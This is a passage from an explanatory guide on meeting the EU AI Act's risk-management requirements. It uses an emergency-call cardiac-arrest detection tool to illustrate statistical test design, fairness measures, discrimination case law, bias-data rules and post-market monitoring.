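*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, also passes a system only if the lower bound reaches the limit. It uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter because it splits the 5% between the two ends. The lower bounds become 76.5% and 81.1%, and the verdicts stay the same. The verdicts could differ in a closer case, so the test plan should state which type of interval it uses.

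A small test can also fail a good tool:

| Arrests in the test | Hits needed to pass | Chance that a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 35% |
| 200 | 170 | 55% |
| 400 | 334 | 82% |
| 600 | 497 | 94% |

With 100 arrests, the company would probably fail a tool that is five points better than the limit. It should therefore choose the sample size by deciding how often it is willing to reject a good tool. This dispatch centre would need about five months to collect 400 arrests.

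The false-flag rate needs a limit too, but there is plenty of data for testing it. If the tool flags 300 of 10,000 ordinary calls, the upper bound on its false-flag rate is about 3.3%, which would meet a limit of 3.5%.

### Which calls belong in the test

The formula assumes that the company draws its test calls independently and at random from the calls the tool will face. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how an unrepresentative sample distorts the result, using the example of software that tells dogs from cats. The software recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker promises 90% overall. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the overall accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure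 by weighting their cat and dog results in that proportion.

An emergency-call test with too many calm witnesses would make the tool look better than it is in the same way. To avoid this, Wiesbrock models how often each operating condition occurs, and the tester draws cases from that model. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on driverless trains. The test results can be no more reliable than the frequencies in the model, so the company should take those frequencies from the dispatch centre's records where it can.

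Test cases can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Three bystanders may phone about the same collapse, and if the tool recognises one call, it will probably recognise the others. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem with several skin images from one patient, and suggest that splitting the data by patient may be better. The company could count each patient once, or use bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing patients from the test set and recording how much the result varies.

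### Proving that a failure is rare

The company may also want to show that its software crashes on fewer than one call in 10,000. If the true crash rate is *p*, the chance of *n* calls without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. To show that the crash rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 calls without a crash (exactly 29,956), which this centre handles in less than four months. A single crash raises the requirement to about 47,000 calls.

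*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses a different approximation, under which *n* must exceed 3.84/*p* − 3.84, or about 38,400 clean calls. This requirement is stricter mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval.

The rule also shows that some promises are too strict for a provider to test. To demonstrate a sensitivity of 99.9%, the tool would have to catch 3,000 arrests in a row, which is as many as this centre sees in three years.

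Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

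Waymo, a robotaxi company, has now driven about that far. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The mileage alone does not prove the point about deaths, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies and that the cars' behaviour stays the same throughout. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, and Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. (Road vehicles fall mainly under separate EU approval rules, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly.)

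### Fixing the limit before seeing the results

A company that chooses its limit after the test can always pass. It can also mislead itself with a fixed limit, for example by adjusting the score cut-off until the test calls give the required sensitivity. Testing many versions can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose ten versions all have a true sensitivity of exactly 80%, and the company tests each on fresh calls. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%.

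The developers must not know the test calls. Nessler and colleagues warn that information can leak through the training data or what the engineers remember. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, since a set used to decide who may sell a product will eventually influence how developers build it. The ambulance service could help by keeping the latest recordings to itself until the company has frozen version 2.3.

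CEN's draft risk management standard defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test's objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. Under a note in the standard, the written plan belongs in the risk management file. The company should date the plan and include the limit, the confidence level, the number of calls, how it will select them, and how it will treat calls the tool fails to process.

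It may still change the limit for a good reason, such as new evidence on how many patients survive. It should then record the reason and test on new calls. The same applies when engineers have changed the software after a failed test and want to try again.

### Testing twenty groups at once

Suppose the tool works equally well for twenty groups of callers. The company tests each group for a shortfall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, meaning a measured shortfall that is due to chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one is 64%, so engineers could spend months trying to fix a problem that does not exist.

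The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. But real shortfalls become harder to detect, which is a bad trade-off when a shortfall can lead to deaths. The company could instead use the uncorrected tests as a first screen and check each flagged group on new calls.

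The problem reverses if the company has to demonstrate 80% sensitivity in every group. A bad tool is unlikely to pass all twenty tests by luck, so no correction is necessary, but a good tool will probably fail at least one. With 400 arrests per group and a true sensitivity of 85% in each, the tool has an 82% chance of passing for any one group but only about a 2% chance of passing for all twenty. Testing every group this way would also need 8,000 arrests, or eight years of calls at this centre. The plan should therefore specify in advance for which groups the company must demonstrate that the tool meets the limit, and which groups it will only screen for shortfalls.

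### When the data are too few

Some kinds of arrest, such as those after a drowning, are rare. To demonstrate 80% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a test needs at least 14 arrests with no misses. If the system misses one, the test needs at least 22.

Besides success and failure, the AAM/5C model allows the verdict "inconclusive". This verdict fits 85 hits in 100, because the two-sided interval runs from about 76% to 91% and includes the limit. With 70 hits, the interval would end at about 79%, below the limit, and the company would know that the tool falls short. An inconclusive result does not justify release, because the company has to show that the tool meets the requirement.

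The company can collect more calls, but it must not continue until the tool passes, because every extra look at the results increases the chance of passing by luck. It can plan two looks and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each, which keeps the total chance of wrongly passing the tool to at most 5%. After 85 hits in 100, the bound is 76.5%, so the company continues. If the tool reaches 340 hits in 400, the bound is 81.1% and the tool passes.

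Recordings from other dispatch centres can help if the calls are similar. The company can also oversample the rare calls and weight the results afterwards. Nessler and colleagues accept this, and using some synthetic samples, if the developer can justify it mathematically. Actors could record simulated drowning calls, but a system that performs well on actors may not perform as well on frightened parents.

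If there is still too little evidence, the company can narrow the intended purpose. It might exclude calls made through an interpreter, state this in the instructions and make the tool display "no assessment" during those calls. Exclusion would work poorly for drownings, because a dispatch centre cannot turn these calls away and the tool may not identify them in time. For drownings, the company should report the few results it has, with their wide margin of error, and warn dispatchers not to rely on the tool.

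### Testing on live calls

Article 9(7) allows providers to test in real-world conditions, and Article 60 sets the rules for systems listed in Annex III. The provider must register the test and submit a plan to the market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Participants must give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time.

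Consent is the main difficulty in testing an emergency-call tool. A caller whose father has just collapsed cannot stop to read a consent form, and the exception to the consent rule covers only law enforcement. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, which clearly covers dispatchers who act on the tool's flags and may also cover callers and patients.

The company could run the tool on live calls without showing anyone its flags. This would reveal poor sound, late flags and overloaded servers without affecting anyone's treatment. It may still count as real-world testing, which the draft risk management standard defines as temporary testing "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", so the company should ask the authority before it starts. Data protection law also applies, even to old recordings.

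A silent test cannot show whether dispatchers act on the flags, so the company would still need simulated calls or a full trial. *ComplianceAtlas* considers it a gap if a provider tests a classifier only offline or in a laboratory. This is stricter than Article 9(7), which makes real-world testing optional. But given the disappointing Copenhagen trial, a provider should have a good reason for skipping live testing.

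### Research on statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want to base certification on statistical tests. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer would then test the system with RoMA, a procedure that does not require access to the model's internals. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's confidence in the strongest wrong answer for each. It fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a safety margin.

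This approach is attractive because the value judgement is made publicly before the measurement, which an outsider can repeat. But gRoMA starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly. For the emergency-call tool, it would measure how often noise makes the tool miss an arrest it had caught, but would leave out the 150 arrests the tool misses even without added noise. The certificate would therefore cover robustness and could not replace a sensitivity test.

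The number of test images required is also a problem. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with an automatic braking system and use a limit from aviation of one failure per billion operating hours. They call the example a proof of concept and did not certify a deployed system. Their safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results but is very conservative. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion would require about 2.3 billion billion images. The result would still be a rate per image, which the developer would have to convert into a rate per hour.

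RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. That accuracy is good for ordinary error rates but far too coarse to confirm a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal curve often fails to fit when the disturbances are typing errors in text given to a language model.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound even at ordinary error rates. With 340 hits in 400 arrests, the lower bound is 78.9%, so the emergency-call tool would fail a test that it passes with the exact method. The company has no reason to use the inequality for a simple count of hits and misses.

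*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Alves and Kalinowski, 2026) proposes a method closer to ordinary quality control. The provider sets limits, samples cases from each relevant group, uses bootstrapping to estimate a confidence interval, and summarises the result in a capability index. Manufacturers use such indices to express how comfortably a process stays within its limits, given how much it varies. Alves and Kalinowski applied the method to two industrial AI systems, interviewed AI experts, and concluded that it was feasible and valuable. Interviews can show that people find a method usable, but not that the systems it passes are safe.

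## Setting limits for discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights

The emergency-call tool could reach its 80% objective and still fail one group of callers badly. Suppose that callers who are not native speakers of Dutch report 100 of the 1,000 cardiac arrests. If the tool flagged only 20 of those and 780 of the other 900, it would flag 80% of all arrests.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to assess risks to the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, privacy and human dignity, in the same way as risks of injury. Many lawyers doubt that this is possible. Discrimination is the easiest case because providers can at least measure it, but the available measures conflict with each other.

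### An interference treated like an injury

The Act treats an interference with a right like a physical injury, as a harm with a probability and a severity. The draft risk management standard that CEN sent to its members applies probability and severity to rights as well as to health and safety, and bases its method on "product-safety-focused risk management". *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) notes that no earlier EU product law of this type had included protecting fundamental rights among its aims.

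Safety engineers accept some harm in return for a benefit, but a right is supposed to protect a person even when everyone else would gain from ignoring it. If recruitment software saves an employer a thousand hours but rejects two good candidates because of their surnames, the saved hours do not justify the rejections.

Harms to rights are also hard to count. A burn ends up in a hospital record, but a rejected candidate usually never learns the reason, and someone who avoids demonstrations because of face recognition leaves no record. Even when the facts are clear, people may disagree about whether they amount to a violation. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that the answer depends so much on context that only a judge can decide. On that view, a provider that estimates the probability of a violation is partly predicting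 how a court would rule.

People also seldom choose these risks, but this is a weaker objection to setting limits than it looks. A patient agrees to an operation, while a caller does not choose the dispatch centre's software and probably doesn't know that it is analysing the call. But pedestrians do not choose the cars that might hit them either, and car safety can still have limits.

Ho-Dac draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. Many of the dangers that make a system high-risk are to fundamental rights, so a provider that left rights out of its risk management would neglect much of the Act's purpose. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes the law's approach to risk as a compromise between protecting rights and obtaining the expected benefits of AI. Providers have to implement this compromise because it is now law, even though it may be uncomfortable.

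### How courts weigh rights

Courts weigh most rights against other aims. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limitation if it is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered error rates when doing this in its 2022 judgment *Ligue des droits humains*, which concerned the automated screening of air passengers' data. The Court noted that human review had found at least five in six of the people flagged to be false matches. It let the scheme stand without naming an acceptable error rate, but it read the rules narrowly and stressed that a person must review each match.

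Proportionality is stricter than weighing benefits against harms, because a measure fails the test if a less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. An engineer can apply this part of the test. If the emergency-call tool works just as well when the company deletes recordings after 30 days, keeping them for five years is unnecessary, however unlikely a leak is. But the company lacks the independence of a judge, who hears both sides and publishes reasons. It would be weighing other people's rights against sales of its own product.

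Some rights cannot be weighed against any benefit. Nobody may torture or enslave a person, and no EU state may send someone to a country where they face a serious risk of torture. The criterion for these rights has to be a prohibition, because it makes no sense to tolerate any rate of violations.

Even a prohibition is hard to apply to software that makes mistakes. The Act classifies software that helps officials examine asylum applications as high-risk rather than banning it, although any such software will sometimes assess a truthful applicant as not credible. The provider cannot promise zero errors, but it can reject any design in which a software error could by itself cause someone to be sent back, for example by making sure that an official examines the whole application before rejecting it. The prohibition then applies to the decision procedure as a whole, though only if the official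 actually examines the application.

### Severity without numbers

The draft standards do not require a provider to put a number on severity. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard defines severity as a measure of the possible consequences of harm and adds that the definition "does not imply numerical measure". For rights, the provider has to consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk. (This draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, so the published wording may differ.)

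The company could use these factors to compare three of the tool's possible effects on rights:

| Effect | People affected | Can anyone remedy it? | Who is most exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses more arrests when the caller is not a native speaker | A few dozen patients a year | Not if the patient dies | Migrants and their families |
| Staff listen to recordings without needing to | Possibly thousands of callers | Partly | Callers who report violence at home |
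| The company keeps recordings too long | Up to 100,000 callers a year | Mostly, by deleting them | Children and people in a mental health crisis |

Most people would rank the first effect highest because death is irreversible, even though it affects the fewest people. They might disagree about the other two, since one is more intrusive and the other affects more people. Ranking avoids false precision, but the company still needs a rule for weighing the factors, such as "an irreversible harm to health outranks any number of reversible harms", and it should write that rule down before it ranks anything.

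The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a similar approach in a draft method for assessing AI. The method begins with an analysis of the context in which a system will operate, to establish whether the system is likely to pose significant risks to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The result determines how much further assessment the system needs and how closely to involve the people it affects.

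Annex C of the draft risk management standard deals with rights. According to DIN's contents list, it covers who has a legal obligation to respect rights; the scope, strength and character of a right; criteria for accepting interferences; and how to assess the extent of an interference. It is about five pages long and only informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

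Even these headings are useful to the company. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it clearly matters to a public ambulance service. It is less clear how far it binds a private company, but Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks to rights whether or not anyone could sue it for violating them. "Strength" presumably refers to the difference between rights that courts may balance, such as privacy, and those that allow no exception. The company might accept a small, justified interference with privacy, but its criteria could never allow any degrading treatment.

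### Consulting the people affected

A provider judging a risk that other people bear has good reason to ask them about it. Under the guidance in an annex to CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider should consult potentially affected people directly or, where that is impossible, credible independent experts such as human rights organisations. It should plan staff and money for this, identify who could suffer harm (especially disadvantaged groups), set objectives, choose a method that people can use, and report the outcome back to them.

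The annex suggests defining the risk acceptability criteria as one of the objectives, so affected people can help to set a limit as well as comment on it. It also recommends starting to involve them before design begins. A migrants' organisation might tell the emergency-call company that children often phone on behalf of parents who speak little Dutch. The company would then need test calls from children, and it's much cheaper to learn this before collecting the data than after the first release.

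The draft's text on verification again mentions consultation for risks to rights, along with real-world tests, review by independent experts and advice from bodies that enforce rights, but all of these are optional. A provider can choose to consult a friendly organisation, and no organisation can consent to a risk on behalf of everyone it represents. The provider should therefore record whom it consulted, what they objected to and what it changed as a result.

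Part of the guidance would be hard to follow for emergency calls. It recommends that a provider observe the effects of testing on people only after telling them of the material risks and getting their express consent. Emergency callers cannot give that consent, which also makes the Act's consent rule for real-world tests difficult to apply. The company could ask former patients and their families in advance whether a proposed test is acceptable, but their agreement would not count as the caller's consent.

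### The ambulance service's own assessment

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of Annex III systems, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The requirement applies to these systems from December 2027.

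The European Union simplified this task slightly in July 2026. Where a deployer's data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant part. The Commission's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire. A December 2025 guide by Denmark's national human rights institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, mentioned by ETUC, recommends structured deliberation with the people affected. It treats the assessment as a milestone before a deployer decides to use a system.

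An ambulance service can find problems that the provider's tests missed, because it knows its own callers. The tool in this example flags 85% of cardiac arrests when non-native speakers report one in ten of them. If its sensitivity is 70% for those calls and 86.7% for the rest, it would flag only 78.3% at a centre where non-native speakers report half the arrests, and less than 80% wherever they report more than 40%. The service can work this out only if the provider reports the two sensitivities separately.

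### A good average and a bad result

These are the figures that the company finds when it divides the year's arrests by caller:

| Caller | Arrests | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a native speaker | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Native speaker | 900 | 780 | 120 | 86.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

The tool meets the 80% limit overall but not for non-native speakers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 26 percentage points. (This assumes that the company chose this group in advance and did not pick the worst of many.)

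If the tool worked as well for non-native speakers as for everyone else, it would flag about 17 more arrests a year. Assuming, as before, that 30 misses lead to one death, the gap causes about one death every two years. The true figure is probably higher, because a dispatcher who struggles to understand the caller is also less likely to recognise the arrest without the tool.

Averaging the results of separate groups would hide the problem. Gornet and Maxwell describe measures of fairness for face recognition from NIST, the American standards institute. Some compare the groups with the best and worst error rates, while others use the average across groups. Suppose the 900 other arrests came from nine equal groups, each with a sensitivity of 86.7%. The average across all ten groups would be 85%, the same as for a tool that flagged 85% in every group. Comparing the best group with the worst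 exposes the gap but is unstable when groups are small. In a group with 14 arrests, one more miss lowers sensitivity by seven points.

### Three kinds of equality

The company has compared sensitivity, but it could have compared something else. Most statistical definitions of fairness belong to one of three families:

- **Equal selection rates:** the system flags the same share of people in each group, whatever their actual condition.
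- **Equal error rates:** the system has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in each group.
- **Equal calibration:** a given score means the same chance of a real case in each group. For a system that only raises a flag or stays silent, the closest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value.

Equal selection rates are a poor test of discrimination in a tool that screens emergency calls. Older people have more cardiac arrests, so a tool that flagged the same share of calls about 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds would either miss older patients or raise needless alarms about younger ones. Comparing selection rates makes more sense in recruitment, because an interview is a benefit and the record of who was a good candidate may come from biased managers. If so, equal error rates measured against that record would reproduce the bias.

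Equal sensitivity suits the emergency-call tool best because a miss is the worst error and the ambulance crew's finding is a fairly reliable record of what was wrong. Predictive value still matters because if flags on calls from non-native speakers were wrong more often, dispatchers might learn to ignore them, and the benefit of equal sensitivity would disappear.

### Why they cannot all hold

These kinds of equality conflict whenever real cases are more common in one group than in another. Unrealistically small numbers make this easy to see. Suppose the tool receives 100 calls about patients over 65, of whom 50 have had a cardiac arrest, and 100 calls about younger patients, of whom 20 have. In both groups it flags 80% of arrests and 10% of other calls, so the error rates are equal:

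| | Over 65 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False flags | 5 | 8 |
| Share of calls flagged | 45% | 24% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 88.9% | 66.7% |

The selection rates and the predictive values both differ. To make flags equally reliable for both groups while still catching 16 arrests among younger patients, the company would have to cut false flags among younger patients from eight to two. The false-flag rate would then be 2.5% for younger patients and 10% for older ones, so the error rates would no longer be equal. To equalise selection rates instead, the tool would have to flag 45 younger patients. Only 20 younger patients had an arrest, so at least 25 of those flags would be false.

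No clever engineering can avoid this, because the quantities are linked by arithmetic. If *p* is the share of real cases in a group and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

> false-flag rate = sensitivity × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different values of *p*, the right-hand side differs, so their false-flag rates must differ too, unless the tool catches nothing or never raises a false flag. Gornet and Maxwell cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper for this conflict. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores in 2016.

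The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between them. The choice between the two measures of fairness depended on what people thought the courts owed defendants, which no formula could settle.

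A provider can exploit the choice of fairness measure. Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to present only the measure on which their system looks fair. The provider should therefore choose its measure before testing, give its reasons, and report the results on the other measures too.

### No four-fifths rule in Europe

Many software tools for checking bias raise an alarm when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. This threshold comes from recruitment guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but this was always a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen criticised AI researchers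 in 2022 for turning the rule into a general test of fairness. It has lost importance in America since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination.

The emergency-call tool shows that the rule can mean little outside recruitment. The tool's sensitivity is 70% for non-native speakers and 86.7% for native speakers, a ratio of 81%, so it just passes. But its miss rate is 30% for non-native speakers, more than twice the 13.3% for native speakers. Whether the tool passes therefore depends on whether the company compares sensitivities or miss rates.

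EU law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination. The directives on equal treatment prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it is objectively justified by a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Claimants can prove disadvantage with statistics or in other ways.

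In *Enderby* (1993), the Court of Justice left it to national courts to decide whether statistics cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term effect. It came closest to setting a numerical threshold in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap was large enough, but that the government had justified the rule. A provider can hardly derive a safe margin from this case, because the judges disagreed about the same figures.

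Providers and deployers are in a worse position when they cannot explain a system. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that employees could not understand, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. Lawyers may well argue for the same burden of proof when nobody can explain a model's results.

The emergency-call case is further complicated by the difference between language and ethnic origin. The Charter's list of prohibited grounds includes language, but the EU directive on racial equality covers only racial or ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court held that a person's country of birth did not by itself establish their ethnic origin. A claimant would therefore have to connect non-native speakers with particular ethnic groups. The patient need not belong to such a group, however. In *CHEZ* (2015), a shopkeeper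 who was not Roma could complain about a practice aimed at her mostly Roma district, because she suffered from it along with her neighbours. The same reasoning could help a Dutch patient whose Syrian neighbour made the call.

### What a bias standard can settle

The planned European standard on bias, prEN 18283, will define concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to ETUC, it covers bias in the data used to develop, train or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. It addresses only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. A working group reviewed the text in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, but the standard was still in development in July. The planned standard on datasets will build on prEN 18283 to cover the Act's provisions on examining data for bias and correcting it.

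A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC TS 26312, would be closer to the ambulance service's needs. It would help healthcare organisations identify and treat bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems. In February 2026, members of the international committee were still voting on whether to start work on it.

The bias standard will probably not specify how large a gap the company may accept, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that it should not. In their view, a standard can define the available measures and standardise how they are calculated, but it should not choose a measure for a particular use, settle the trade-off between fairness and performance, or set a threshold. A threshold would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which the law does not recognise, and companies could stop improving their systems once they were "fair enough".

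In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell concluded from the case law that the European courts had no consistent threshold for illegal disparity and judged each case in its context. They proposed that developers report a standard statistic, which compares groups after accounting for legitimate differences, and leave its interpretation to judges.

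A provider still needs a limit, because Article 9 requires it to test against thresholds that it defined in advance, and without a limit it would have no fixed point at which to investigate. It can treat the limit as a trigger for action without treating smaller gaps as permitted. If the gap exceeds the limit, the provider does not release the tool until it has found and corrected the cause. If the gap is smaller, the provider still has to fix whatever it reasonably can, and a court may still find discrimination.

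### Limits for the emergency-call tool

The company can start from its existing risk criterion, which allows at most seven preventable deaths per 1,000 arrests. A patient's life is worth the same whoever makes the call, so the criterion should apply to each group and not just to the average. The sensitivity limit can still differ between groups. As calculated earlier, it rises from 80% to 86% if dispatchers recognise only half of the arrests that the tool misses, which may well be the case when the caller is not a native speaker. This group, which the tool now serves worst, would then need the stricter limit.

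The company should also limit the gap between groups, but always together with a minimum sensitivity for every group. Otherwise, it could close the gap by making the tool worse for native speakers. Reducing sensitivity for native speakers to 70% would add 150 misses a year, or five deaths on the earlier assumptions, without helping any non-native speakers.

Two limits might then appear in the test plan: "The tool flags at least 86% of arrests reported by non-native speakers and at least 80% of those reported by native speakers. Sensitivity in the two groups differs by no more than five percentage points." The first limit follows from the number of deaths. The five-point limit is a judgement, and the company should discuss it with the people affected and record why it did not choose three or eight.

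Version 2.3 fails both limits. The obvious remedy is to train it on more recordings of accented speech. The company could also lower the flagging score on calls where the tool's speech recognition has low confidence in the words. This would help non-native speakers, and native speakers on a bad line, without sorting callers by origin. If the change caught 12 more arrests among non-native speakers and added 1,200 false flags, the ratio would be 100 false flags per additional arrest caught, well below the 333 at which the harms balance. But sensitivity would reach only 82%, so the company would still have to improve the model.

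Excluding non-native speakers from the tool's intended purpose would still leave them at a disadvantage, because dispatchers would have help with other callers but not with them. The tool's failures in that group would disappear only on paper. A temporary exclusion might be justified if the tool's silence on calls from non-native speakers misled dispatchers, but it would not be a reason to stop working on the problem.

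This centre receives only about 100 such arrests a year, so proving the improvement in a test with 400 would take four years. The company therefore needs recordings from other centres.

### Finding out who the callers are

To calculate any of these figures, the company has to know which group each caller belongs to. Data protection law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. A company that avoids collecting this data protects its callers' privacy but may never discover that its tool works less well for some groups.

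The Act contains an exception for this purpose, which the July 2026 amendment moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now do so too, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Article does not require this second group to look for bias. According to the preamble, high-risk providers should be able to use the exception before December 2027, while they prepare for the requirements.

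In a joint opinion in January 2026, reported by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of data remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and attaches six conditions to both groups.

First, other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the task. This condition alone may prevent the company from recording callers' ethnic origin. Native language is not itself a special category, and a listener could label each recording "native" or "non-native" without asking where the caller's family came from. Such a label can still hint at ethnic origin, and the recordings contain health information anyway, so the company should not assume that the rules do not apply.

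The data must also be subject to technical limits on reuse, up-to-date security and strict controls on access. The company must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It can keep the resulting counts in its technical documentation, but it may need newly labelled calls to check a later version.

The condition most likely to cause trouble bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. On a plain reading, an ambulance service that labelled its callers' ethnic origin under Article 4a could not send those labels to the company. The service could instead run the frozen version of the tool on its own computers, compare the flags with the crews' findings, and send the company only the numbers of arrests and flags in each group. If a group is so small that the counts could identify a patient, the service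 should combine it with another group or withhold the result.

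## Checking the objectives after release and changing them

A test before release shows how the emergency-call tool handled past calls. After release, the callers change, dispatchers get used to the flags and engineers update the software, but the objective of flagging 80% of cardiac arrests applies in every year of use. The company therefore has to keep measuring the tool's performance and decide in advance which results will make it act, because it could easily explain away a bad month afterwards.

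### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience with a system after release. The provider must collect performance data actively and systematically throughout the system's life, rather than wait for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

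The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it has to exist before release. Under the original Article 72(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the Commission had to issue a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template and a list of what the plan must contain. The July 2026 amendment removed that power. Guidance is due by September 2027 with a template that the amendment's preamble describes as voluntary. Providers can therefore fit the monitoring to their own organisation, but small companies no longer get a form they can fill in and be fairly sure meets the requirements.

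For now, the most detailed outline is the monitoring clause of EN 18286, the quality management standard. In the October 2025 draft from CEN-CENELEC, monitoring runs from release until the system is no longer in use. The provider must list the quality objectives it will monitor and plan how to check "the continued achievement" of each. It must consider technical obstacles, foreseeable misuse, and its dependence on deployers and suppliers. It must also use its own data and feedback from affected people to track whether its measures against risk are working.

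Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats Articles 72 and 73 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products covered by Annex I, although no such product counts as high-risk until August 2028.

### What the ambulance service must do

The company has no direct access to most of the information it needs, because the ambulance service takes the calls and treats the patients. Article 26 requires the service, as deployer, to follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the service has reason to think that the tool may endanger people even when dispatchers use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend use.

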